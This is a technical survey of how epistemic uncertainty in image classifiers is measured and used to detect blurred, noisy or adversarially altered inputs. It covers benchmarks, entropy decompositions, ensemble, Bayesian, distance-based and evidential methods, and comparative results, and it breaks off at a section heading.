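# Using a neural network's epistemic uncertainty to detect and resist corrupted inputs

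## Corrupted inputs, kinds of uncertainty and how detection is scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each class it learned in training, for instance 0.97 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog". Engineers mostly train these networks on clean pictures. In use, the networks also receive pictures that are blurred, noisy or altered by an attacker, and they often assign a wrong class a probability close to 1. Measuring epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from its lack of knowledge, looks like a natural remedy. A network trained only on sharp pictures of cats has learned little about blurred ones, so a good measure of its epistemic uncertainty should be higher for blurred pictures.

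Suppose a classifier receives a badly focused photograph of a cat. Its engineers might want three different things, which are easily confused. The first is an alarm, where a higher uncertainty score prompts the camera to take another picture or a person to look. The class that the network outputs hardly matters for this purpose. The second is for the network to output "cat" despite the blur, and an uncertainty method helps here only if it improves the prediction itself. The third is for the network to learn nothing false from the photograph, which may end up in a training set, perhaps under the wrong label. If the network does learn something false, engineers might train a second network, a surrogate model, that inherits only the original's reliable knowledge.

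Success at one of these is weak evidence about the others. A classifier may label every blurred cat correctly without flagging any of the images as corrupted, and a detector can identify corrupted images perfectly even when the classifier it is used with mislabels every blurred cat.

### Where the corruption comes in

Corruption can enter at test time, in the input the trained network has to classify, or earlier, in the training data. Either kind may be accidental or adversarial.

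| | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Test input | Poor focus, sensor noise, fog, heavy compression | Adversarial example: a small change computed to make the classifier fail |
| Training data | Damaged pictures, wrong labels | Poisoned data: examples altered to teach a wrong or hidden behaviour |

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, drew the line between accidents and attacks at test time in a formula. They measure robustness to corruption as an average:

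$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $(x,y)$ is a picture with its correct label, and $c$ is a corruption, such as fog, from a set $C$ of corruptions weighted by how often they occur. Adversarial robustness is a worst case:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The attacker chooses $\delta$, a change to the pixels within a small budget $b$, for this particular classifier. This matters for an uncertainty alarm because an attacker, unlike fog, can adapt to the alarm by searching for a $\delta$ that changes the predicted class while keeping the uncertainty low.

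### The standard benchmarks

For accidental corruption at test time, researchers lean on a few synthetic datasets. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best known, ImageNet-C, from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 algorithms from four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
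- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each algorithm runs at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the same test set. Each algorithm imitates a flaw found in real pictures. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and defocus blur occurs when a picture is out of focus. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

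To sum up a network's performance on one corruption $c$, Hendrycks and Dietterich add its error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error makes easy and hard corruptions comparable. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, then a common network, scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three quarters of AlexNet's errors. But it also had a lower error rate on clean pictures, 23.9% against 43.5%. On a second version of the measure, which counts only the errors that corruption adds, it scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet. If a study reports only accuracy on corrupted pictures, readers can therefore mistake a more accurate classifier for a more robust one.

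These datasets are for testing only, because once a network has trained on a corruption such as fog, that corruption no longer tests its epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Mu and Gilmer (2019) made a similar benchmark, *MNIST-C*, from the MNIST set of handwritten digits. A network they trained further on one corruption recovered essentially full accuracy on that corruption. But when they trained it on all but one of the 31 corruptions they had collected, accuracy on the held-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7% on average.

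Unlike the other two, MNIST-C has no scale of severities. Mu and Gilmer picked 15 of their 31 corruptions and tuned each to a single level that lowered the networks' accuracy while leaving the digit readable. A simple network's accuracy fell from 99.22% to an average of 91.21% on these corruptions, with 97.32% on brightened digits and 56.33% on digits shifted within the frame. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C omits shifts, rotations and objects that hide part of the scene.

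All three benchmarks keep the label of the original picture. For MNIST-C, Mu and Gilmer inspected the images by eye to make sure that a person would still give the same answer. ImageNet-C includes more extreme corruptions, and its paper describes the severities as running from "negligible to pulverizing". A picture at the most severe end keeps its correct label but may no longer contain enough information to recover it.

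### Shifted inputs and unknown classes

In statistics, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the correct label for each input unchanged. For example, a blurred photograph of a cat should still be labelled "cat". But if a classifier that has only the classes "cat" and "dog" is given a photograph of a teapot, no available output is correct. The literature calls both cases "out-of-distribution" because both inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. Using one term for both causes a fair amount of confusion.

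In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested covariate shift and unknown classes separately. For covariate shift, they used the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich and could check every prediction against a label. For unknown classes, they showed pictures of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy has no meaning in that test, so they could examine only the uncertainty. A detector's success on unknown classes is therefore at best indirect evidence of how well it detects corrupted images of known classes.

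Covariate shift also makes it unclear whether an alarm should signal corruption or a likely mistake. Ovadia and colleagues want predictions to grow more uncertain as the shift increases, assuming that the shift lowers accuracy. Brightening the digits in MNIST-C lowers the simple network's accuracy by about two percentage points, while moving them lowers it by more than forty. An ideal detector of corruption would flag both changes equally, but an ideal detector of likely mistakes would nearly ignore the brightening.

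### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A model's predictions can have aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or randomness in the data, and more data would not remove it. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the example of tossing a fair coin. However many tosses a model trains on, its best prediction is still a 50% chance of heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more of the right data would reduce it. Smith and Gal describe this as having too little data to determine the network's parameters well.

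Blur can produce both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the same photograph. The uncertainty is aleatoric where blur has erased everything that distinguishes a cat from a small dog, and epistemic where the distinguishing features remain in a form the network never learned to use. However, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call this split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the class of models and the features chosen.

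The definition includes the words "the right data" because more data of the wrong kind can leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as what more training data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition and the field's standard measure can contradict each other. In Young's construction, all training examples come from a region A, where the labels are fair coin tosses. In a region B, which has no training examples, a single hidden bit fixes the label. More examples from A carry no information about that bit, so the measured epistemic uncertainty in B stays at its maximum however many are added, but one labelled example from B removes it entirely. Corruption looks like a milder case of this. Another million sharp photos of cats might do little to help a network handle blur, while Mu and Gilmer's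 retraining experiment suggests that examples of the corruption itself help a great deal.

To put numbers on the two kinds, a researcher needs several predictions for the same input, for example from separately trained networks or from random variations of one network. The unit is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two classes, entropy is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at half and half. Write $p_1,\dots,p_M$ for the predictions of $M$ models and $\bar p$ for their mean. Then

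$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The term $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the model, which is how much one would learn about which model is right by finding out the true label. In practice, it is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) worked out this split for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights, and the split has since become standard.

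An example with two models and two classes is enough to show how it behaves. Each pair gives the probabilities of "cat" and "dog", and the uncertainties are in bits.

| Model A | Model B | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.745, 0.255) | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
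| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

When the models give opposite answers, each fairly confident, the total is 1 bit and slightly more than half of it is epistemic. When both output half and half, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric because the models agree completely. Entropy alone therefore cannot separate an ambiguous picture from an unfamiliar one, which is the argument for using mutual information instead. The mixed case, with one confident model and one undecided, corresponds to what *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, describes as epistemic uncertainty about whether the aleatoric uncertainty is large or small.

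Now suppose that the picture in the bottom row is a dog. Both models are confidently wrong, and the decomposition gives almost no uncertainty of either kind. It doesn't use the true label, so it gives the same numbers when both models are right. A cleverer split does not help, because entropies are never negative and so the mutual information cannot exceed the total. As Smith and Gal note, a low-entropy prediction guarantees a low epistemic score. They add that attackers lower entropy as a side effect of raising the probability of a wrong class. Rudner and Toner (2024) warn more generally in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that all the networks in a group may output the same incorrect answer, and that users cannot rule this out for a given input. This is the most important failure for corrupted inputs, and how often it happens is an empirical question.

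Mutual information is also a flawed measure of ignorance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) compares two states of belief about the probability of "cat". If every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which people usually take to represent complete ignorance, the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. If the probability is known to be either 0 or 1, with both equally likely, it is 1 bit. An alarm only needs to rank inputs, so this odd scale matters only if it puts them in the wrong order. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites 2025 work by Tomov and colleagues for a more worrying claim, that existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty perform almost at random once aleatoric uncertainty is more than trivial. Heavy blur and noise plausibly create that much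 aleatoric uncertainty.

### Scoring the alarm, the answers and the learning

The alarm is usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted input has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clean one. If two clean pictures score 0.1 and 0.3 and two corrupted ones score 0.2 and 0.6, the corrupted picture scores higher in three of the four clean-corrupted pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A confidently misread picture like the one in the table's bottom row lowers the AUROC, because its uncertainty score is lower than that of any clean picture that is even slightly ambiguous.

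AUROC does not depend on how common corruption is, which makes studies easier to compare but can mislead anyone who has to run the alarm. Suppose an alarm goes off on 90% of corrupted pictures and 10% of clean ones. If half of all pictures are corrupted, nine alarms in ten are genuine. If one picture in a hundred is corrupted, only about one alarm in twelve is genuine. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on how common corruption is. Precision is the share of alarms that are genuine, recall is the share of corrupted inputs that the alarm catches, and the area summarises precision over all levels of recall. The chance level of AUPR equals the share of corrupted inputs in the test, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing that share.

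Plain accuracy and the mean corruption error measure whether the network still answers correctly. Calibration measures whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. If a network is 90% confident on each of a thousand blurred pictures and gets 600 right, the gap is 0.3. Calibration can therefore show whether the model's confidence stays trustworthy under corruption, but not how well a detector picks out individual inputs. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model that ignores the picture and always outputs the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated but useless. They therefore also report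 the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Both reward predictions that are informative as well as calibrated.

Selective prediction evaluates a model's uncertainty and its predictions together. The researcher rejects the inputs on which the model is most uncertain and measures accuracy on the rest, usually while raising the share of rejected inputs step by step. The area under the resulting accuracy-rejection curve is high if the model is accurate before any inputs are rejected, if its uncertainty is higher on the inputs it gets wrong, or both. Flagging a corrupted image that the model would have classified correctly does not improve the score.

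These scores can rank the same methods differently. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of uncertainty methods on ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the base network. A single network with no special treatment was highly competitive in selective prediction on ordinary test pictures, but an ensemble of separately trained networks clearly beat it at detecting pictures of textures, plants and animals from outside the training distribution.

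To find out whether a model has avoided learning from bad inputs, researchers have to train the network or its surrogate and then test it, because no uncertainty score measures this. They test its accuracy on clean inputs and, if someone has poisoned the data, also test it on inputs designed to trigger the hidden behaviour.

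## How epistemic uncertainty is computed from a neural network

The entropy split described above needs several predictions for the same picture, but an ordinary classifier gives only one. Many methods therefore produce more predictions, while others replace the split with a different number, such as the picture's distance from the training pictures. None of these methods can measure missing knowledge directly, so each assumes that missing knowledge is linked to something a computer can calculate. The score rises for a blurred picture of a cat only if that assumption holds for such pictures.

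### Ensembles, sampled weights and dropout

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train several copies of a network on the same data from different random starting weights. They run a picture through every copy and calculate the mutual information of the predictions, which measures how much the copies disagree. Training pushes the copies towards the same answers only on sharp pictures of cats, so engineers assume the copies will disagree about blurred ones.

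Computing time grows with the number of copies. Hofman and colleagues needed roughly 3 hours on one GPU to fine-tune a single network on ImageNet, and about 25 hours for methods that use ten. Running more networks after training also takes longer. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025), one network took 2.2 seconds to process the CIFAR-10 test images, and an ensemble of five took five times as long. The researchers then trained a single student network to reproduce the range of the ensemble's predictions, which cut the time to about 2.3 seconds. But each round of training the student took as long as a round of training all five networks, and those five have to be trained first.

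Bayesian neural networks give a more principled reason for looking at disagreement. The researcher starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any training, for instance a standard Gaussian for each weight. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over weights $w$ after the data $D$:

$$p(w\mid D)\ \propto\ p(D\mid w)\,p(w)$$

Epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among the predictions of all plausible weight settings, with each setting counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute this disagreement exactly for a network with millions of weights.

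Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to the exact posterior. The algorithm treats the weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion using the equations of physics. As *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) explains, the recorded positions become candidate samples from the posterior. A further step accepts or rejects each candidate. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) notes that algorithms of this type need only a function proportional to the posterior, which is usually easy to compute. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used the whole training set at every step and spread the sampling over hundreds of TPUs, Google's AI chips. The paper calls this the most precise tool for studying the posterior, although correct samples are guaranteed only in the limit of endless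 sampling. The method is mostly useful as a reference for judging methods that need less computation. Even an exact posterior depends on the chosen prior and architecture.

Variational inference requires much less computation. It fits a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, to the posterior by optimisation. Hofman and colleagues gave each weight its own mean and standard deviation and drew 100 sets of weights per prediction. This version makes the convenient but surely false assumption that the weights vary independently of one another.

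Using dropout to estimate uncertainty takes even less computation. During training, many networks randomly set a fraction of their internal activations to zero, which discourages them from relying on any single one. If engineers leave dropout on at test time and run the same picture repeatedly, the predictions vary. Engineers assume that this variation approximates sampling from the posterior. A sharp picture of a cat contains plenty of redundant evidence, so the network should still classify it as a cat whichever activations drop out, while its answer for a blurred picture may depend on which ones remain. A network that already uses dropout needs no extra training, but each picture requires many passes through the network.

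Epistemic scores from dropout seem to depend heavily on the dropout rate and the number of passes. Wang and colleagues dropped 10% of activations in each of 10 passes. Their epistemic score separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.51, which is practically chance, and they suspect that the sampled networks were too similar. The total uncertainty from the same passes reached 0.89. Hofman and colleagues dropped 50% in each of 100 passes, and their epistemic score reached 0.90 on the same two datasets. They also used a different architecture, so the dropout settings may not explain the whole difference.

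### When all the members are wrong together

Every method so far depends on the predictions differing when they are wrong. But the members of a deep ensemble usually share an architecture, a training set and a training procedure, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose that all the cat photos in the training set are sharp and that fur texture is the easiest way to recognise a cat. All ten members may then rely on fur texture. If blur removes it, they may all output "dog" with similar confidence, and the mutual information would stay near zero. Adding an eleventh member trained the same way would probably not help.

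A check by Hofman and colleagues suggests that this kind of agreement is common. They replaced mutual information with a measure that is zero whenever all members choose the same top class, and it was zero for most inputs, including those from unknown classes. No class is correct for those inputs, so the members were agreeing on a wrong answer. Such inputs can be detected mostly because some members are more confident than others. On pictures of textures, switching to the cruder measure lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 0.825 to 0.762.

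Sharing more of the network makes detecting unknown classes harder. Hofman and colleagues also tested a "sub-ensemble", which has ten separately trained output layers on top of one shared network. On CIFAR-10 it detected unknown classes with an AUROC of about 0.50, although it was as good as a normal network at selective prediction. The members of their full ImageNet ensemble all started from the same pretrained weights and differed only because of randomness in training. Ten networks trained from scratch might well have done better.

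Some methods try to force the ensemble's members to differ. One in the benchmark rewards each member for having large weights, which should make the members' predictions fail in different ways on unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10 it detected unknown classes slightly worse than a plain ensemble. Another method, which starts members with a strong bias towards different classes, did about as well as an ordinary ensemble scored by the same measure. Neither result is encouraging, but both tests used unknown classes, so they are weak evidence about blur.

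### Uncertainty added to the end of one network

A classifier's early layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer turns the features into class scores. Several methods keep most of a trained network fixed to reduce computation.

The Laplace approximation starts with the trained weights $w^*$ and puts a Gaussian around them:

$$p(w\mid D)\approx \mathcal N\big(w^*,\,H^{-1}\big)$$

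$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at $w^*$, with the prior included in the loss. If changing a weight raises the loss steeply, the data determine that weight well and the Gaussian is narrow in that direction, but if the loss hardly changes, the Gaussian is wide. Sampling several sets of weights from the Gaussian gives the predictions needed. This assumes that the plausible networks all lie close to the trained one, whereas a deep ensemble can include very different solutions.

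ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so $H$ would have more than 600 trillion entries. Engineers approximate it, or apply the method only to the last layer. A Bayesian last layer can also learn its Gaussian during training, as the variational version does. Either way, if $\phi$ is the feature vector and $S_k$ the covariance of the weights for class $k$, the variance of that class's score is

$$\phi^{\top} S_k\,\phi$$

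The variance is large when the features point in a direction that the training data left undetermined. A blurred image of a cat raises it only if the earlier layers give the image unusual features. The variance also scales with the square of the length of the feature vector $\phi$, so a corruption that weakens all the features would lower it.

Epinets take a different route to many predictions. An epinet is a small network added to a large one, introduced by Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) sets out the steps. The epinet takes the features $\sigma(x)$ of the large network together with a random vector $z$, the "epistemic index", and adjusts the large network's output $f(x)$:

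$$\hat y(x,z)=f(x)+g_{\text{learned}}(\sigma(x),z)+g_{\text{prior}}(\sigma(x),z)$$

The prior part is a random network that stays fixed during training. To fit the labels for every $z$ on training inputs, the learned part must cancel the random variation from the prior part. The method assumes that this cancellation does not extend to unfamiliar inputs, where changing $z$ should still change the prediction.

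Osband and colleagues found that epinets made better joint predictions, which are predictions for several labels at once, than ensembles of hundreds of networks, with orders of magnitude less computation. Joint predictions can reveal epistemic uncertainty that predictions for single labels cannot. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for an unfamiliar kind of picture. If it is uncertain because it has not learned that kind of picture, it should expect two such pictures of the same animal to have the same label. If each label is random, it should treat the two labels as independent. Joint prediction is a sensible test of epistemic uncertainty, but doing well on it does not guarantee that a model will detect corrupted inputs well. The epinet also works from the large network's features, so it cannot respond to a blur that leaves them unchanged.

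### Distance and density in feature space

If unfamiliar pictures have unusual features, engineers can skip the sampling and measure how unusual the features are. Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) keeps a central point for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian to the training features of each class and scores a picture with features $z$ by

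$$u(x)=-\log\sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of its features. The score rises when blur moves the picture's features away from every class. A third method, the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), replaces the last layer with a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. These methods need one pass per picture, and Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, call the added cost at test time negligible.

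All of them fail if the network maps unfamiliar pictures to familiar features. Classifiers have a reason to do this. Training rewards them for discarding whatever does not help to separate the classes, and the discarded information may include exactly what makes a blurred picture look odd. Postels and colleagues describe the result, known as feature collapse, as making detection from high-level features impossible. The usual countermeasure is to require distances between features to reflect distances between inputs:

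$$c_1\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\ \le\ \lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert\ \le\ c_2\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

The lower bound keeps the network from mapping different images to nearly the same features, and the upper bound keeps small changes in the image from causing large changes in the features. DUQ enforces both bounds with an extra penalty during training. DDU and SNGP use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input.

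The weak point of these methods is how they measure the distance between inputs, which is normally the pixel-by-pixel difference. Brightening a photograph of a cat changes every pixel but leaves the cat easy to recognise. Postels and colleagues warn that preserving a possibly meaningless distance can make a network overly sensitive. When they tested labelling every pixel instead of classifying whole pictures, the uncertainty from these methods was a considerably worse indicator of mistakes under realistic shifts than the uncertainty from dropout. That might be acceptable for detecting any change in the input, but not for detecting likely mistakes.

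### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible predictions in a single pass. For $K$ classes, it gives $K$ numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, each at least 1, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the $\alpha$s. The epistemic score, called vacuity, is

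$$u(x)=\frac{K}{\sum_{k}\alpha_k}$$

With ten classes and every $\alpha_k=1$, the vacuity is 1, its maximum. If the $\alpha$ for "cat" is 91 and the rest are 1, the vacuity is 0.1 and the probability of "cat" is 0.91. The value $\alpha_k-1$ is meant to count the evidence for class $k$, and a blurred picture should provide less evidence.

If all the cat pictures in the training set are sharp, it is not obvious why the network would learn to output less evidence for a blurred one. Posterior networks, a variant, are designed to address this. They estimate the density of each class's training features and multiply it by the number of training examples, so a picture whose features are far from those of every class gets almost no evidence. This method again depends on good features.

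A deeper objection is that the correct label indicates which class should get more probability, but not how spread out the network's distribution over probabilities should be. Wang and colleagues point out that no true Dirichlet labels exist to train on. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, analysed a wide range of these training objectives and found problems of convergence and of identifiability, meaning that the objective may not single out one answer. They also concluded that the resulting epistemic scores are relative rather than absolute. A vacuity of 0.1 therefore has no fixed meaning as an amount of ignorance, although an alarm that only ranks pictures could still use the scores.

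Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) criticize evidential deep learning more harshly in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* Epistemic uncertainty should vanish as the right data accumulate, but earlier findings, which they built on, showed that the evidential version remains even with infinite data. They argue that these networks are better understood as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, and that when the networks work in practice, they do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly. Adding uncertainty about the model itself helped, but it required more computation, which loses part of the advantage of using a single pass.

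### Gradients and learned perturbations

Training changes a network's weights in proportion to the gradient of its error, so a large gradient means the network would have to change a lot to fit an example. In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Lee and AlRegib (2020) assume that the required change is larger for unfamiliar inputs. The true label is missing at test time, so they use an artificial one that marks every class as correct. They compute the picture's error against this label in one forward pass, then the gradients for each group of weights in one backward pass. The squared sizes of these gradients form the picture's profile.

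For a familiar picture, the network should only need to connect existing features to the strange label, but for an unfamiliar one it should also need new features. In a first test with a network trained on handwritten digits, gradients were small for digits and significantly larger for other pictures, while the error values overlapped. Lee and AlRegib's full method then trains a small detector on profiles from both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Because the detector is trained on examples of what it must catch, its success does not show how raw gradients would perform on a corruption that nobody anticipated.

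Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, avoid retraining the classifier by inserting a small module into it. The module takes the features $m$ at some layer and outputs altered features $m'$. The original network then finishes its calculation from both, giving outputs $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$. Training adjusts only the module, to minimise

$$\lVert \hat y-\hat y'\rVert_1-\lambda\,\lVert m'-m\rVert_1$$

The module thus learns to change the features as much as it can without changing the output. At test time, the epistemic score is $\lVert \hat y-\hat y'\rVert_1$. This assumes that changes that are harmless for familiar pictures will disturb the output for unfamiliar ones. For small changes, the score is approximately the network's sensitivity times the size of the change, which connects CUPID to gradient methods even though it computes no gradient at test time.

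Xu and Fan tested CUPID on a classifier for glaucoma, an eye disease. In detecting eye photographs from two other collections, its epistemic score had AUROCs of 0.877 and 0.978, against 0.733 and 0.869 for dropout. For ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, CUPID's aleatoric score did better than its epistemic one, at 0.983 against 0.898, but on one of the eye collections the aleatoric score's AUROC was 0.379, worse than chance. The labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" therefore do not seem to predict reliably which score will be better at detecting a given kind of input. Removing the term that pushes the features apart, the most distinctive part of the method, lowered the epistemic score's AUROC only from 0.877 to 0.839, with a spread between runs of 0.02 to 0.03, so that term may not matter much.

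### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that a model treats as possible, with no weights saying which are more likely. The simplest way to get one is to take the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives each class, and to include every distribution within those limits. The epistemic score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set $Q$:

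$$u(x)=\max_{p\in Q}H(p)-\min_{p\in Q}H(p)$$

This needs no training beyond the ensemble's own. Wang and colleagues describe the extra calculation as marginal, particularly with ten classes or fewer.

The credal score is much more sensitive to outlying members than mutual information is. If nine members give "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.5, the mutual information is only about 0.15 bits because the nine dominate the average. The credal score is about 0.92 bits because the set includes probabilities from 0.5 to 0.99. This sensitivity may help detect blurred images when only one member becomes uncertain about them, but it also lets one badly trained member raise the score. If all ten members confidently give the same wrong answer, the set is tiny and both scores stay low.

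A single network can also output credal sets. Manchingal (2025) developed one in *Epistemic Deep Learning* that assigns belief to groups of classes, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single classes. The width of the corresponding credal set serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. This assumes that the network learns to assign more belief to larger groups when it lacks knowledge.

### The probly benchmark

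Researchers who introduce a method usually choose how to test it, so a common test such as *probly*, published in November 2026, is valuable. Hofman and colleagues compared a single ResNet-50 with 23 alternatives on ImageNet, averaging three runs of each. They used total uncertainty to decide which pictures to reject in selective prediction, and epistemic uncertainty to separate ImageNet pictures from pictures of unknown classes in detection. The "close" unknown classes resemble ImageNet's own, while the "distant" pictures are textures and a collection of plants and animals. The detection test did not include corrupted copies of ImageNet pictures.

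The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for selective prediction and the AUROC for detection.

| Method | Selective prediction | Close unknown classes | Distant unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal set from the same ensemble | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
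| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Variational Bayesian last layer | 0.917 | 0.683 | 0.708 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| DDU (feature density) | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP (feature distance) | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network (evidential) | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The plain ensemble and the credal methods built from several trained networks both outperform the single network on distant classes, but the plain ensemble's lead almost disappears on close ones. The credal set in the fourth row uses the same ten networks as the plain ensemble, so its advantage over that ensemble comes entirely from how it summarises their disagreement. However, two credal methods that do not combine several trained networks scored below the single network at detection.

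Only six of the 23 alternatives beat the single network at selective prediction, and by small margins. Evidential methods are among the worst at both tasks, which fits the theoretical criticism. DDU beats the single network on distant classes but does much worse than it on close ones, so it is hard to guess how DDU would handle mild blur.

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's class scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. It does not estimate missing knowledge, yet it achieves more than half of the ensemble's gain on distant classes. A better AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a method has measured epistemic uncertainty.

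Hofman and colleagues also tested that more directly with active learning, in which a model repeatedly chooses new examples to have labelled and then trains on them. Epistemic uncertainty should work especially well here, since it is meant to be the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. On one artificial dataset, an ensemble that chose by epistemic uncertainty averaged 78.3% accuracy over the rounds, while a single network with randomly chosen examples averaged 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble beat random choice by 84.3% to 79.4%, but mainly because ensembles predict better than single networks. In both cases, choosing by total uncertainty worked at least as well as choosing by epistemic uncertainty.

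## What theory says about uncertainty on corrupted inputs

The case for using disagreement as an alarm has two premises. Corrupted inputs lie far from the training data, and models that agree on the training data disagree far from it. If both are true, a blurred photograph of a cat should divide an ensemble, and engineers can treat the disagreement as a sign of corruption. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build on a formula from earlier work on regression, in which epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density $p(x)$ of the training inputs:

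$$\sigma_{\text{epistemic}}(x)\ \propto\ \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

One experiment tested the formula on a program that learned to reach a target on a small grid. During training, the program started in the left half and the target was in the right half, and for the test these positions were swapped. A network with ten output heads, each trained on its own random share of the data, gave more varied predictions on the swapped grid throughout training, as the formula predicts. With dropout, uncertainty was higher on the swapped grid at some stages of training and lower at others. So the formula holds for some methods at best.

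### Whether corrupted inputs lie far from the training data

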